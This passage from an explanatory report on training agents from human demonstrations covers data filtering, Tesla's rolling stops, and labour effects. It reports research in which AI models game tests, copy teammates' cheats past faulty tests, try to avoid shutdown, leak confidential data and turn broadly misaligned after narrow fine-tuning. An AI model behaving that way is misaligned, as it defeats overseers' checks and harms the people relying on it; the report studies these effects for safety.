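Less skilled teachers produced less capable robots, and the gap was widest on the task that required precision. The last row combines two sets of 100 demonstrations, so its policies had twice as much data as those in the first row. The policy without memory still got worse, but the better policy, which had memory, improved. Discarding everything the inexperienced operators recorded would therefore have made the better policy less capable.

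Memory helped the robot arm policies, although information about the past harmed the driving policies. This is probably because a person steering a robot arm may be partway through a correction that the current picture doesn't show, so memory helps to explain the next movement. Developers can't assume that memory will help or harm a policy, and have to test the policy by running it.

### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

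Many developers now use software to decide how much each demonstration should count. The general form is

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} L\big(\pi_\theta(s_t^i),\, a_t^i\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of demonstration $i$. Setting it to zero removes the demonstration altogether. *TUCO* (2026), in a review of these methods, separates those that score a demonstration by its own qualities from those that score its effect on the policy.

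Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, scored demonstrations for shakiness. They asked five people at a retirement facility, most of them in their eighties, to teach a robot to open a microwave. Each gave 15 to 20 demonstrations, many of them hesitant and jerky. The researchers used each participant's demonstrations to fine-tune a separate copy of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model. Models trained on all of a participant's demonstrations opened the microwave in an average of 15% of attempts. When software removed the worst-scoring 40% before training, the average was 38%. Each model had only 20 attempts, and one participant's improved only from 10% to 15%, but the overall gain is large.

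Their score comes from the path $x_1, \ldots, x_T$ of the robot's hand. The software breaks the path down into slow and fast oscillations, with $X(\Omega)$ giving the strength of each frequency $\Omega$, and adds up their power:

$$W = \sum_{\Omega} |X(\Omega)|^2 = T\sum_{t=1}^{T}|x_t|^2$$

Sojib and colleagues interpret a high $W$ as a sign of jerky movement. But the second equality, a standard identity in signal processing, shows that the score as written depends on how long the demonstration lasts and how far the hand is from the origin, not on jerkiness. A slow but perfectly smooth demonstration would score badly. The method may work mainly because unskilled people take longer, as Mandlekar and colleagues found in their own data.

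Scores based on the style of movement have a bigger weakness. A person can do the wrong thing smoothly. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, tested seven filters in a simple simulation of a robot carrying an object to a target. He put flaws into 40% of the demonstrations and trained policies on 150 demonstrations each time:

| Flaw | Clean demonstrations only | Flawed ones included | After the best filter |
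|---|---|---|---|
| Movements that are shaky or cut short | 72% | 55% | 71% |
| Letting go of the object halfway | 63% | 36% | 48% |

Bedi attributes the difference to averaging. Shaky movements go too far left about as often as too far right, so they largely cancel out, but every early release teaches the robot to open its hand at the same wrong moment. The cancelling was far from complete, since shaky and shortened demonstrations still led to a 17-point drop. The best filter for early releases compared each demonstration's whole path with the most similar ones. Filters that used only the robot's commands gave no clear benefit, and with one that favoured smooth movement the policy fell to 27%, although that drop could be chance.

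Bedi invented the flaws and chose the second kind so that some of the filters would miss it. He ran each test only three times, and the results varied widely for the shaky demonstrations. The exact numbers are therefore uncertain, but the problem he describes also applies to the invoice clerks. The clerks who skip the bank check are faster and make fewer movements, so a filter that selects for efficiency would keep their recordings and drop the careful clerks' recordings.

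The alternative is to judge demonstrations by what they do to the policy. For *CUPID*, Agia and colleagues let a trained robot try the task 25 to 100 times and noted which attempts succeeded. They then used influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a demonstration $\xi$, the quantity they want is

$$\Psi(\xi) = \frac{dJ}{dw_\xi}$$

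where $J$ is now the policy's expected success and $w_\xi$ is the demonstration's weight. A negative value means that the demonstration makes failure more likely. Retraining the policy without each demonstration in turn would give a similar answer, but would take far too long.

This method found problems that a person watching the recordings would miss. In one test, a robot had to tuck a bin under a shelf. Two-thirds of the demonstrators slid the bin and the rest picked it up. Both techniques worked until the researchers secretly changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which made sliding fail every time. The original policy always slid the bin, so it always failed. After the method reweighted the data towards picking up, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. A filter that favoured consistent movement kept too many sliding demonstrations because they looked neater.

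On a two-armed robomimic task, a policy trained on less than a third of the demonstrations did better than a published policy trained on all of them. But on the square nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the result worse. A filter that helps with one task may discard good data on another. Agia and colleagues also improved a large pretrained robot model by fine-tuning it on the filtered data, so pretraining on broad data hadn't made the model robust to bad examples.

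*Quality over Quantity* (2026) also uses influence functions, but applies them to individual actions. It reports gains of up to 30% in success on a real robot over methods that compare demonstrations by their features. The approach could suit screen recordings, in which a clerk may do 39 steps well and one badly. OpenCUA's automatic review also works step by step, though it may not detect a skipped check.

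### Tesla and the rolling stop

Many drivers roll slowly through stop signs, and Tesla's cars have done it too, but in the best-known case they did not learn it from drivers. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, could pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes this as a designed function. It worked only if the driver had enabled it, the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road at the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

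Tesla's engineers had therefore programmed a common human habit into the car on purpose. Chief executive Elon Musk said "there were no safety issues", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), and Tesla knew of no crashes. The company removed the function with a software update.

Copying drivers' mistakes became an issue for Tesla when it replaced its hand-written driving rules with a neural network trained on video from customers' cars. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla made the switch for city driving in 2024 and for motorways at the end of September that year. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), human labellers graded the videos and looked for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". An engineer named Shroff said the company used only "data from humans when they handled a situation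 well".

When Musk demonstrated an early version of Tesla's new driving system in August 2023, the car slowed down at a stop sign but didn't stop. InsideEVs reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data stopped completely. Musk said that regulators had insisted on full stops, so Tesla had to train the system specially to make them, presumably by giving it many examples of the few drivers who stop fully.

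If Elluswamy's figure is right, a policy that copied ordinary drivers exactly would stop fully at one stop sign in 200, and even careful drivers must often roll through. Tesla would need to search about two million recordings to collect 10,000 full stops. It would also have to check why each driver stopped, because many probably stopped for a crossing car, and a policy trained on those examples might learn to stop for cars rather than for signs. The most useful recordings show a driver stopping at an empty junction.

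The two systems also have to be fixed differently. In 2022 Tesla could fix the problem by switching off one function. The network has no line of code for stop signs, so the company had to change the training data, retrain the network and test whether the behavior was gone.

### When agents do better than their teachers

Averaging can make an agent steadier than any of the people it copies. If each person's click misses the centre of a button by a random amount with spread $\sigma$, the average of $n$ people's clicks has a spread of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 people and a typical miss of ten pixels, the average typically misses by one pixel. But averaging fails when there are two good ways to do something. If half the demonstrators reach round the left of a vase and half round the right, the average path hits the vase. Robot policies therefore often learn a range of possible actions instead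 of a single average. When Mandlekar and colleagues removed this feature, success on one two-armed task fell by more than half.

Taking the most common action has a similar benefit for separate choices. Suppose a job has five checks, and clerks forget each one 10% of the time, independently. They complete all five in 59% of runs. An agent that always does what most clerks do at each step would complete all five every time. But it would also repeat any mistake that most people make, so if most drivers didn't stop at a stop sign, an agent that learned from them this way would never stop there.

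Selecting good demonstrations can also produce an agent that is better than its average teacher. Tesla says its system imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". In *Article 39*, a safety case for European regulators, the company reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. These figures don't show that the network alone drives better than people, because a human driver supervises it and can take over. Tesla also couldn't adjust for traffic, weather or time of day, and drivers may use the system more when driving is easy.

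Reinforcement learning can take an agent furthest beyond its demonstrators, as it did in OpenAI's Minecraft project, because it rewards results rather than similarity to the demonstrations. But letting the agent practise seems to be important. Mandlekar and colleagues tried methods that apply reinforcement learning to existing recordings, without letting the robot practise. On recordings made by other robot policies, the best-known of these methods lifted a cube in 91% of attempts, compared with 65% for plain cloning. On the six people's recordings of the nut task, it succeeded in only 14% of attempts, compared with 53% for cloning.

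An agent that practises still improves only at what the reward measures. A reward model like the one Song and colleagues built measures whether the agent fulfilled the instruction. An agent told to approve an invoice will usually fulfil that instruction even if it skips the bank check. If one invoice in 500 is fraudulent, skipping the check would earn the same reward on the other 499, and any bonus for speed would make skipping the better strategy. The company could avoid this by rewarding the check itself, or by altering the bank details in a fifth of the practice invoices and penalising the agent for each of those it pays.

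## Can demonstrations teach an agent to break rules?

A training set can include recordings of people breaking rules, such as a clerk who clicks through a security warning to save time or opens a colleague's salary file out of curiosity. This is different from a mistake, such as forgetting to check a supplier's bank details. An agent trained on recordings of rule-breaking might repeat the act in the same situation. It might also break related rules that nobody broke in the recordings, for example by marking a document as reviewed without opening it. Or its whole character might change, so that it lies or gives dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to office work.

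The evidence for repetition is strong. Researchers have also produced both wider effects, but with data they built for the purpose rather than recordings of people at work.

### Repeating what people did

Behaviour cloning copies forbidden actions as readily as it copies mistakes. The longest record of this comes from code models, which learned from software that people had published, including its flaws. Pearce (2021, *Asleep at the Keyboard?*) gave GitHub's Copilot, an early coding assistant, 89 programming tasks in which it could easily introduce serious security flaws. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable.

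*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2022) tested Copilot on 153 files in which a programmer had introduced a known vulnerability. The researchers deleted the faulty lines and everything after them, then let Copilot continue. It wrote the same flaw about 33% of the time and the eventual fix about 25% of the time. They concluded that Copilot isn't as bad as human developers, but they had picked only cases in which a person had failed, so the human failure rate was 100% by design. Other programmers working on the same files might well have introduced the flaws less often than Copilot did.

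*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the bugs that code models write come from their training data. The researchers took 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects, along with their fixes, and checked whether each version appeared in the public code collection used to train several open models. They then had the models complete the code five times. The models wrote the buggy line far more often than the fix, especially when the collection contained only the bug. Having only the fix in the collection helped very little.

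The models also favoured the bug when they had seen neither version, so they had not copied every bug. Human mistakes often look like the most natural next line. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues had already found that Codex, the model behind Copilot, produced known one-line bugs up to twice as often as the correct code. The review *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) counts ten papers linking vulnerable training code to insecure output. In one, researchers tested this more directly by adding malicious hardware designs containing a trigger to the training data. The model reproduced the malicious part when they used the trigger.

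Newer models still write insecure code. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven popular language models. All seven wrote code with vulnerabilities, most of them of high or critical severity.

Most programmers who write insecure code do so by accident, unlike employees who dismiss a warning on purpose. But the training doesn't depend on motive, so if employees usually click "Ignore" when a certificate warning appears, the agent usually will too.

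An agent could become more biased than the people it learned from. Suppose the managers in a set of recordings approve 60% of leave requests from one group of staff and 40% of equally good requests from another. An agent that can tell the groups apart, by names or other clues, would copy this gap if it sampled its actions. If it always took the most likely action, it would approve every request from the favoured group and none from the other.

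### From one rule to another

Much of the research on wider effects concerns reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned language models on more than a thousand examples of reward hacking on small, harmless tasks such as writing a poem. The models went on to reward hack in new settings. GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down.

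*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) comes closer to computer use, because the training data consisted of about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent did an ordinary job, such as analysing students' test results, by calling software tools. The agent sometimes also shut down or slowed another program, or opened something without permission. After training on these trajectories, Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs of a simulated scenario, up from 4.6%, although the trajectories showed other kinds of misconduct.

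More than half of that increase did not depend on rule-breaking. Harmless trajectories written by the same language model raised the rate to 15.5%. In other tests, the blackmail rate stayed below 3% and no scheming appeared. Dixit used only one prompt for the leaking test, so different wording could change the exact rates a lot.

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, likewise found that harmless demonstrations can weaken an agent's safety training. After fine-tuning on ordinary web tasks, Llama-3.1-8B completed 22% of ordinary tasks in one web test, up from 2%, and 62% of harmful tasks in another, up from 24%. Some of the increase in harmful tasks comes from greater competence, because a model that can barely use a website can't do much harm on one. But Llama's refusals also fell, from 32% to 8%. Two other models refused slightly more often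 after fine-tuning, yet still completed far more harmful tasks than before. A developer who recorded only well-behaved clerks would therefore still have to check whether the agent had become too willing to obey harmful requests.

### Can a narrow habit change an agent's character?

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The paper's title has become the name for this effect, but the term doesn't cover a model repeating what it was trained to do. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a model trained to give bad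 medical advice doesn't show emergent misalignment by giving more of it.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original experiment. Training on secure code didn't cause the effect. In the standard tests, training on the same insecure code didn't cause it either when the user had requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. The flaws were identical, so the effect seems to depend on what they imply about the assistant who wrote the code.

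In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in four open models. Each training run used 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and afterwards 17% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The researchers then looked inside the models for patterns of activity that this training had strengthened. One pattern in Google's Gemma 3 responds to attempts to talk an assistant into an "evil" mode. Strengthening it in a model with no harmful training made 62% of its answers misaligned. Weakening such patterns in a model trained on harmful advice could bring the rate close to 1%.

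This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed the character of these models, at least. The bad persona was there before the fine-tuning, and a few thousand examples made the models more likely to adopt it.

### Has anyone tried this with recorded work?

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent on recordings of employees breaking rules and then checked its other behavior. Nearly all experiments on these wider effects used training data written by language models. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which fine-tuning on human data caused emergent misalignment.

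They ran the closest thing to a direct test. From a million web pages, they picked the ones that most strongly activated the harmful patterns, many of them about villains, domination or manipulation, and trained models on about 1,000 at a time. At most 4.6% of answers became misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent, so the training had mostly damaged the model. When they instead trained models on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same pages, the misaligned share reached 10.4%, with under 10% incoherent.

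That reassurance may not apply to workplace recordings. Vetter and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the question-and-answer format, phrasing typical of a language model, or both. A raw screen recording has neither, but a processed one can have both, because each example starts with an instruction and, in OpenCUA, Claude writes the reasoning behind every click.

The added reasoning also supplies a motive that the recording doesn't contain. If a person dismisses a warning, a model could write that the alert is a known false alarm, or that nobody will notice. Because the stated purpose mattered so much for insecure code, which explanation the model writes might affect the agent more than the click does. That is a guess, but a developer could easily test it.

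### Copying a teammate without retraining

An agent can also pick up misconduct from an example it sees while working. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task.

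Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

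Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably right. The first is that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, since they copied the same code much less often without it. The second is that agents learn from the cheat a method that passes when every honest attempt has failed, which would explain why so many copied rejected cheats.

The habit was much less durable than one learned in training. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. A fresh agent given only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time. A company can therefore remove most of the problem by starting a new conversation, whereas a habit learned in training reaches every customer. Vaid considers it an open problem whether accepted cheats do lasting harm if they enter a training set.

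These agents copied other agents on coding problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But an office agent that reads a team's messages would also see how people get around the rules. It might copy them even if the developer had removed every such example from its training data.

### The argument for imitating people anyway

A few thousand recordings of office misconduct may teach a language model nothing new, because it has already read about fraud, snooping and prejudice in enormous detail. The personas that Vetter and colleagues found support this. The recordings could still do harm by making the agent more likely to act on what it already knows. GPT-4o, for example, knew about Nazis before its fine-tuning but praised them only afterwards.

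A better argument is that reinforcement learning, the main alternative to imitation, creates faults that no person demonstrated. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), rewarding an agent only for finishing its tasks reduced the share of restricted tasks it completed safely from 72.9% to 25.0%. Taking away reward for violations raised the share to 91.7%, so the fault came from what the developers chose to reward. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers made it misaligned more broadly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe an Anthropic experiment in which models that discovered cheats during training on coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated ways.

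Imitation may also keep an agent predictable. Let $E$ be any event that could happen during a task, such as a clerk sending company money to a private account. Then

$$P_{\text{agent}}(E) \;\le\; P_{\text{human}}(E) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference between the agent's and the human's chances of producing any given outcome over the whole task. If almost no clerk would steal the money and $\delta$ is small, the agent almost never will either. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove a related bound for a learner that asks the human when it is unsure. An agent trained by reinforcement learning alone has no such limit, because it may find a strategy that no person would consider.

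Imitation gives good protection against bizarre or extreme acts but very little against petty, common ones, which workplace recordings are likely to contain. If clerks skip the bank check 30% of the time, the same inequality allows the agent to skip it 30% of the time as well. Small errors also add up over a long task, which makes $\delta$ larger. An agent doesn't fear losing its job, so a habit that a manager would have stopped in one clerk could continue in thousands of copies. Developers who use reinforcement learning after imitation, as OpenAI did for its Minecraft agent, can also lose some of the protection.

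### What filtering, labels and later training achieve

If reviewers can spot the bad examples, removing them should make an agent repeat them less often, but it may not stop wider effects on its behaviour. When Dixit had a language model delete every harmful step from the trajectories, the trained agent still leaked information 24.6% of the time, compared with 24.9% without the filter. The model that wrote those trajectories had been told to include hostile acts, which may have affected everything else it wrote. Real clerks get no such instruction, so the result might not apply to recordings of their work. Still, a developer who finds a serious violation would be safer discarding the whole session than cutting out one click.

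Improving the text used early in a model's training doesn't seem to help either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained on text that had been filtered, or supplemented with examples of well-behaved AI, and all of them became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning.

With labelling, developers keep the bad examples but tell the agent what is wrong with them. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeBranch* that copying safe behaviour alone doesn't teach an agent why it is safe. They let a simulated household agent break a safety rule, rewind to the step that caused the violation, and get a safe alternative from the agent. They then train the agent by comparing the two versions, which differ only at that step. For a screen recording, a developer could pair the click on "Ignore" with a click on "Report to IT" from the same screenshot.

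Inoculation prompting changes the instruction instead of the demonstration. If a clerk skipped the bank check, the developer rewrites the training instruction to say "approve this invoice without checking the bank details". Skipping the check then follows the instruction, so the agent is less likely to learn to skip it when a user gives the normal instruction. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on a small model trained entirely on code that cheated its tests. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training.

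The method also reduced flattery, abusive language and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews. But its effect depends on wording, and in the flattery test it worked much less well when the researchers changed "Behave as if" to "Respond as if". Prompts that drew out the bad behaviour before training usually worked best. Wichers and colleagues also found no significant loss of performance when they used the prompts on clean data, though one model got worse at following instructions. Developers might therefore be able to use inoculation on recordings that nobody has fully checked.

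Telling a model that cheating is fine isn't a substitute. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training a model on synthetic documents to change its beliefs didn't protect it from emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking.

Developers can also mix in good examples or add them afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues tested both, along with methods that present the bad behaviour as acceptable. They asked ordinary questions first, then added a cue that resembled the training data, such as a request to format the answer as code. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

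| Remedy | Model | Ordinary questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 80% harmless chat with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 10,000 harmless examples after insecure code | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.4% |
| Users request insecure code for a good purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Inoculation, with another model's wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 21.6% |
| Inoculation, with the model's own wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 11.6% |

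Later training did best here, although *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found only a partial recovery in a model that reads images. The result for mixing matters most for workplace data, where misconduct would be a small share of the recordings and tied to particular situations. If clerks break rules mainly in the month-end rush, the agent might pass every ordinary test and still break rules then. Developers would have to test it with the same applications, deadlines and wording as the recordings.

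For inoculated models, the cue in the table was the training prompt, so a user who typed something similar could bring the behaviour back. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a further round of training meant to prevent this, which teaches the model to answer with the prompt as it would without it.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could hire office workers to do several thousand tasks at a mock company, with their consent to be recorded. The tasks would include security warnings, private folders that nobody needs to open and forms that are tedious to fill in honestly. Under ordinary time pressure, some people would break the rules without being asked to. The researchers would then train copies of one model on equal amounts of different data:

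| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Sessions in which people broke rules | Measures the full effect |
| The same tasks done properly | Separates the effect of rule-breaking from that of fine-tuning |
| Rule-breaking sessions with the offending steps removed | Tests whether filtering steps is enough |
| The same violations written by a language model | Tests whether human data differs from synthetic data |

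Recordings of people doing tasks properly are essential because agents already stray without any bad examples. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reports 158 actions in existing test runs that departed from the user's task although nobody had attacked the agent. About a sixth of these actions were harmful.

Each trained agent would face the same warnings as in the recordings, then different rules that nobody had broken in them, and finally questions unrelated to work. Every test would run with and without cues from the recordings. The researchers should also train versions with and without model-written reasoning. To detect a rise in misconduct from 1% to 3% by the usual statistical standards, they would need about 760 attempts per group. They would also need several training runs of each kind, because results can vary between runs.

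At OpenCUA's total cost of about $1.50 a task, recording 4,000 tasks would cost about $6,000, plus the cost of building the mock company. If the agents only dismissed the same warnings more often, developers could treat misconduct as a quality-control problem and delete the offending steps. If the agents also began to open private files that nobody in the recordings had touched, developers would have to discard whole sessions, and perhaps everything recorded by certain people. Volunteers who know that researchers are watching will probably behave better than employees doing their normal work, so if the experiment found no effect, researchers would need to repeat it with recordings from real workplaces.

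## Does recording work concentrate economic and political power?

Recording work gives employers more bargaining power over people whose skills an agent can learn, especially if the agent can learn them from other people's recordings. There is less evidence that recording also entrenches the largest AI developers. The concentration of political power is the most serious danger, but it is also the least certain because it depends on AI doing most of the work that companies and governments now need people for.

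### A skill the company can keep

An experienced clerk knows which suppliers send misleading invoices and whom to call about them. Much of this knowledge isn't in any manual, so the company has to keep paying the clerk to use it. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, compare this to renting the knowledge. If recordings can train a system to do what the clerk does, the company owns a version of that knowledge and can use it in every office for little more than the cost of computing.

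This can lower the clerk's pay even if the clerk keeps the job. In a simplified version of their model, which ignores what the clerk could earn elsewhere, the wage is

$$w = \beta\,(y - \alpha)$$

Here $y$ is what the clerk produces, $\alpha$ is what the trained system would produce if the clerk left, and $\beta$ is the clerk's share of the difference, $y - \alpha$. Suppose the clerk produces 100 a day and the two sides split the difference equally. Without AI, the clerk earns 50. If the system could produce 60 alone, the wage falls to 20, although the clerk does the same work.

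In practice, wages would rarely fall that far, because a rival employer might still offer 45. But if a developer sells the trained agent to every employer in the industry, the rival's offer falls too. A general agent like the one Meta wanted to build is therefore a greater risk to a clerk's wages than a system that only one company uses.

### What the best customer-support staff taught the others

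The best evidence that recorded skill can move from one worker to another comes from a tool that only gave advice. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by online chat for a large American software company. Over several months from autumn 2020, the company gave 1,636 of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant suggested replies, which they could edit or ignore.

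The assistant raised the number of problems people solved per hour by 15% on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth had no significant gain and solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. New staff who had the assistant did as well after two months as staff without it after more than six. Managers influenced who got it first, which could have biased the results, but a small pilot that chose people at random found effects in the same direction.

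The assistant's supplier had trained it on the company's past chats and given extra weight to those of top performers. The beginners' gains therefore probably came partly from the chats of colleagues who gained almost nothing themselves, though GPT-3's general knowledge probably helped too. Less skilled staff began to write more like skilled ones, and people who had used the assistant for a few months stayed faster even when it broke down.

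If a beginner with software can perform nearly as well as a veteran, the company has less reason to pay the veteran more. Managers estimated that performance bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical worker's pay. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they couldn't tell whether the best staff lost money or received anything for the use of their chats.

The company still needed its experts. Over time they accepted more of the assistant's suggestions, which left fewer original answers for the next version to learn from. The researchers saw no decline in the assistant during the study, but it can't learn about a fault in a new product from old chats. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that an AI tool at Alibaba shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but just as many customers came back within three days, and the tool disrupted the work of top performers.

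Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees a wider effect on pay. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that wages have grown more slowly in occupations exposed to AI, while employment in them hasn't changed. The bargaining model predicts this pattern, but exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and his finding doesn't separate AI trained on workers' records from other AI. Studies of employment disagree, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites one in which unemployment rose less in exposed occupations than in others, and another in which job advertisements for exposed occupations fell more, starting in 2022.

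### Leverage while the system is learning

Sarah O'Connor argues in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) that the people who know a job have bargaining power until a system has learned it. The investment firm Bridgewater found that general AI models were right about half the time when they searched news and financial documents for relevant information, while a smaller model that Bridgewater's own experts helped train was right about 85% of the time. Ford rehired veteran engineers to improve automated quality checks that weren't working well enough.

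In *Training Your Replacement*, Gans and Landry (2026) model how training AI on people's work could affect their pay. Employers often pay people more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have more to lose if they are fired. But somebody whose good work trains a replacement will lose the job anyway, which makes dismissal a weaker threat. The employer then has to pay more to get the same effort, and in their model the worker ends up better off than if AI didn't exist. If the AI learns very quickly, however, the employer may hire nobody rather than pay the higher wage, so the job disappears even though it is never automated.

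The two models mostly describe different stages. Gans and Landry point out that wages could rise while a system learns and then fall for the workers who remain. Their result also depends on workers being able to hold something back without being caught. An analyst can leave out the reason for a judgement, for example. But a developer that records thousands of people can do without any one of them, and a company that wants video of sewing can record at another factory.

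Holding back knowledge also does harm. In an experiment described in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, Cullen and colleagues studied 971 people who answer online surveys for money. Half watched a video explaining that AI can learn from records of people's work, including their survey answers, and 41% of them refused a $10 bonus for sharing their past answers. Among the others, whose video left that out, 25% refused. People who behave this way at work leave their colleagues worse notes. In the model, the loss can be large enough to hurt the employer as well.

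O'Connor also warns about a loss of control. In the early 20th century, the engineer Frederick Taylor had managers time American factory workers, then used the results to tell the workers how to do each job and how long to take, and strikes followed. A company with a model of its best clerk could do much the same by requiring its other clerks to follow the model's suggestions.

### Do recordings favour the biggest developers?

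Few companies employ tens of thousands of skilled people they could record, as Meta does, and fewer could also afford its stake in Scale AI. A popular product may be an even better source, because its users create new records every day. In April 2026, SpaceX secured the right to buy the AI coding company Cursor for $60 billion, according to Platformer. About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies used Cursor's software. The technology analyst Ben Thompson listed Cursor's data among its attractions, along with its product and customers. By comparison, Google paid $10 million for Spirit's entire archive, which will never grow. But most of Cursor's price was surely for the business rather than the data.

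A successful agent could keep extending its lead, because more users produce more recordings, which improve the agent and attract more users. But the gains from extra data look modest. In the *Open-HumanWAM* robot tests, ten times as much human video raised the success rate by only a few percentage points. A small lead can still matter over a long task, where errors add up, but nobody seems to have measured whether it attracts enough new users to keep the cycle going.

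Recordings of one customer may be harder for rivals to match. LongNAP, the model that predicts people's next actions on their phones, worked much better when it had trained on the person's own history. A company whose agent has recorded its clerks for a year would lose that advantage by switching to a competing agent, unless it could take the recordings with it.

Newcomers can also get data by labelling existing video automatically, as Standard Intelligence did, or by using free datasets such as AgentNet and NVIDIA's human video, and they can replace some recordings with synthetic data. AgentNet cost only about $32,000 to make, while Meta expected to spend up to $135 billion on its AI expansion in 2026. The cost of computing probably keeps out far more competitors than the cost of recordings. Specialised work is an exception, because no open dataset shows how Bridgewater's analysts judge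 the news.

Open data helps smaller developers, but it can weaken the bargaining position of the people recorded. Once Build AI has published a million hours of factory work, a tailor has less leverage in refusing to wear a camera, because developers can already download similar recordings. Competition among data suppliers has a similar effect. Mercor, Micro1, Objectways and many others sell recordings, but only a few AI laboratories can buy them in bulk. When suppliers undercut one another, those laboratories save money and the suppliers have less left to pay contributors.

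### Foody and Acemoglu on the jobs that remain

The people who lose bargaining power could still do well if AI creates enough other work. Brendan Foody, the chief executive of Mercor, and Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at MIT, disagreed about this in separate interviews for CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*, a *60 Minutes* report on 4 October 2026. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) quotes both interviews. Foody said AI was "changing human work" and called this evolution natural. Acemoglu said the number of people with jobs training AI was small "relative to the number of people who will be replaced".

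Mercor's figures support Acemoglu on this point. The company says it pays out more than $2 million a day. At the $20 to $200 an hour that *60 Minutes* gave for typical trainers, that pays for about 10,000 to 100,000 hours of work, or 1,250 to 12,500 people working eight-hour days. By comparison, the United States alone has more than a million bookkeeping clerks. The jobs can also end suddenly. In September 2025, xAI dismissed at least 500 of the tutors who trained Grok.

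But Foody's argument doesn't require everyone to become an AI trainer, because new work can appear elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, show how automation reduces the share of income that goes to workers, while new tasks that people do better than machines increase it. They attribute slower American job growth over the previous three decades to faster automation, slower productivity growth and a slowdown in the creation of new tasks, which still appeared but too slowly to offset the other two.

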